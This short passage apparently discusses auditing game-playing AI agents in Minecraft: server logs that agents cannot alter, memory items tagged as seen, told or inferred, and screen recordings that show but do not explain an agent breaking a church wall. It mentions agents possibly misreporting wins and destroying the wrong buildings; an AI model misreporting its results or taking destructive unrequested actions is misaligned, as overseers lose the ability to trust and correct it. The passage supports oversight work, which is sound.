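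An audit needs records that the agent can't alter. In the Gemini run, the server recorded deaths and achievements in its own log, so nobody had to rely on the agents' own reports that they had won. MineNPC-Task marks each item in the agent's memory as seen, told or inferred. If the agent demolishes the wrong house, an auditor can check whether a player gave it the wrong name or the agent guessed.

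A recording of the screen and key presses can show that an end-to-end agent broke the church wall and when it did so, but usually not why. The player may therefore not know what to forbid next time.
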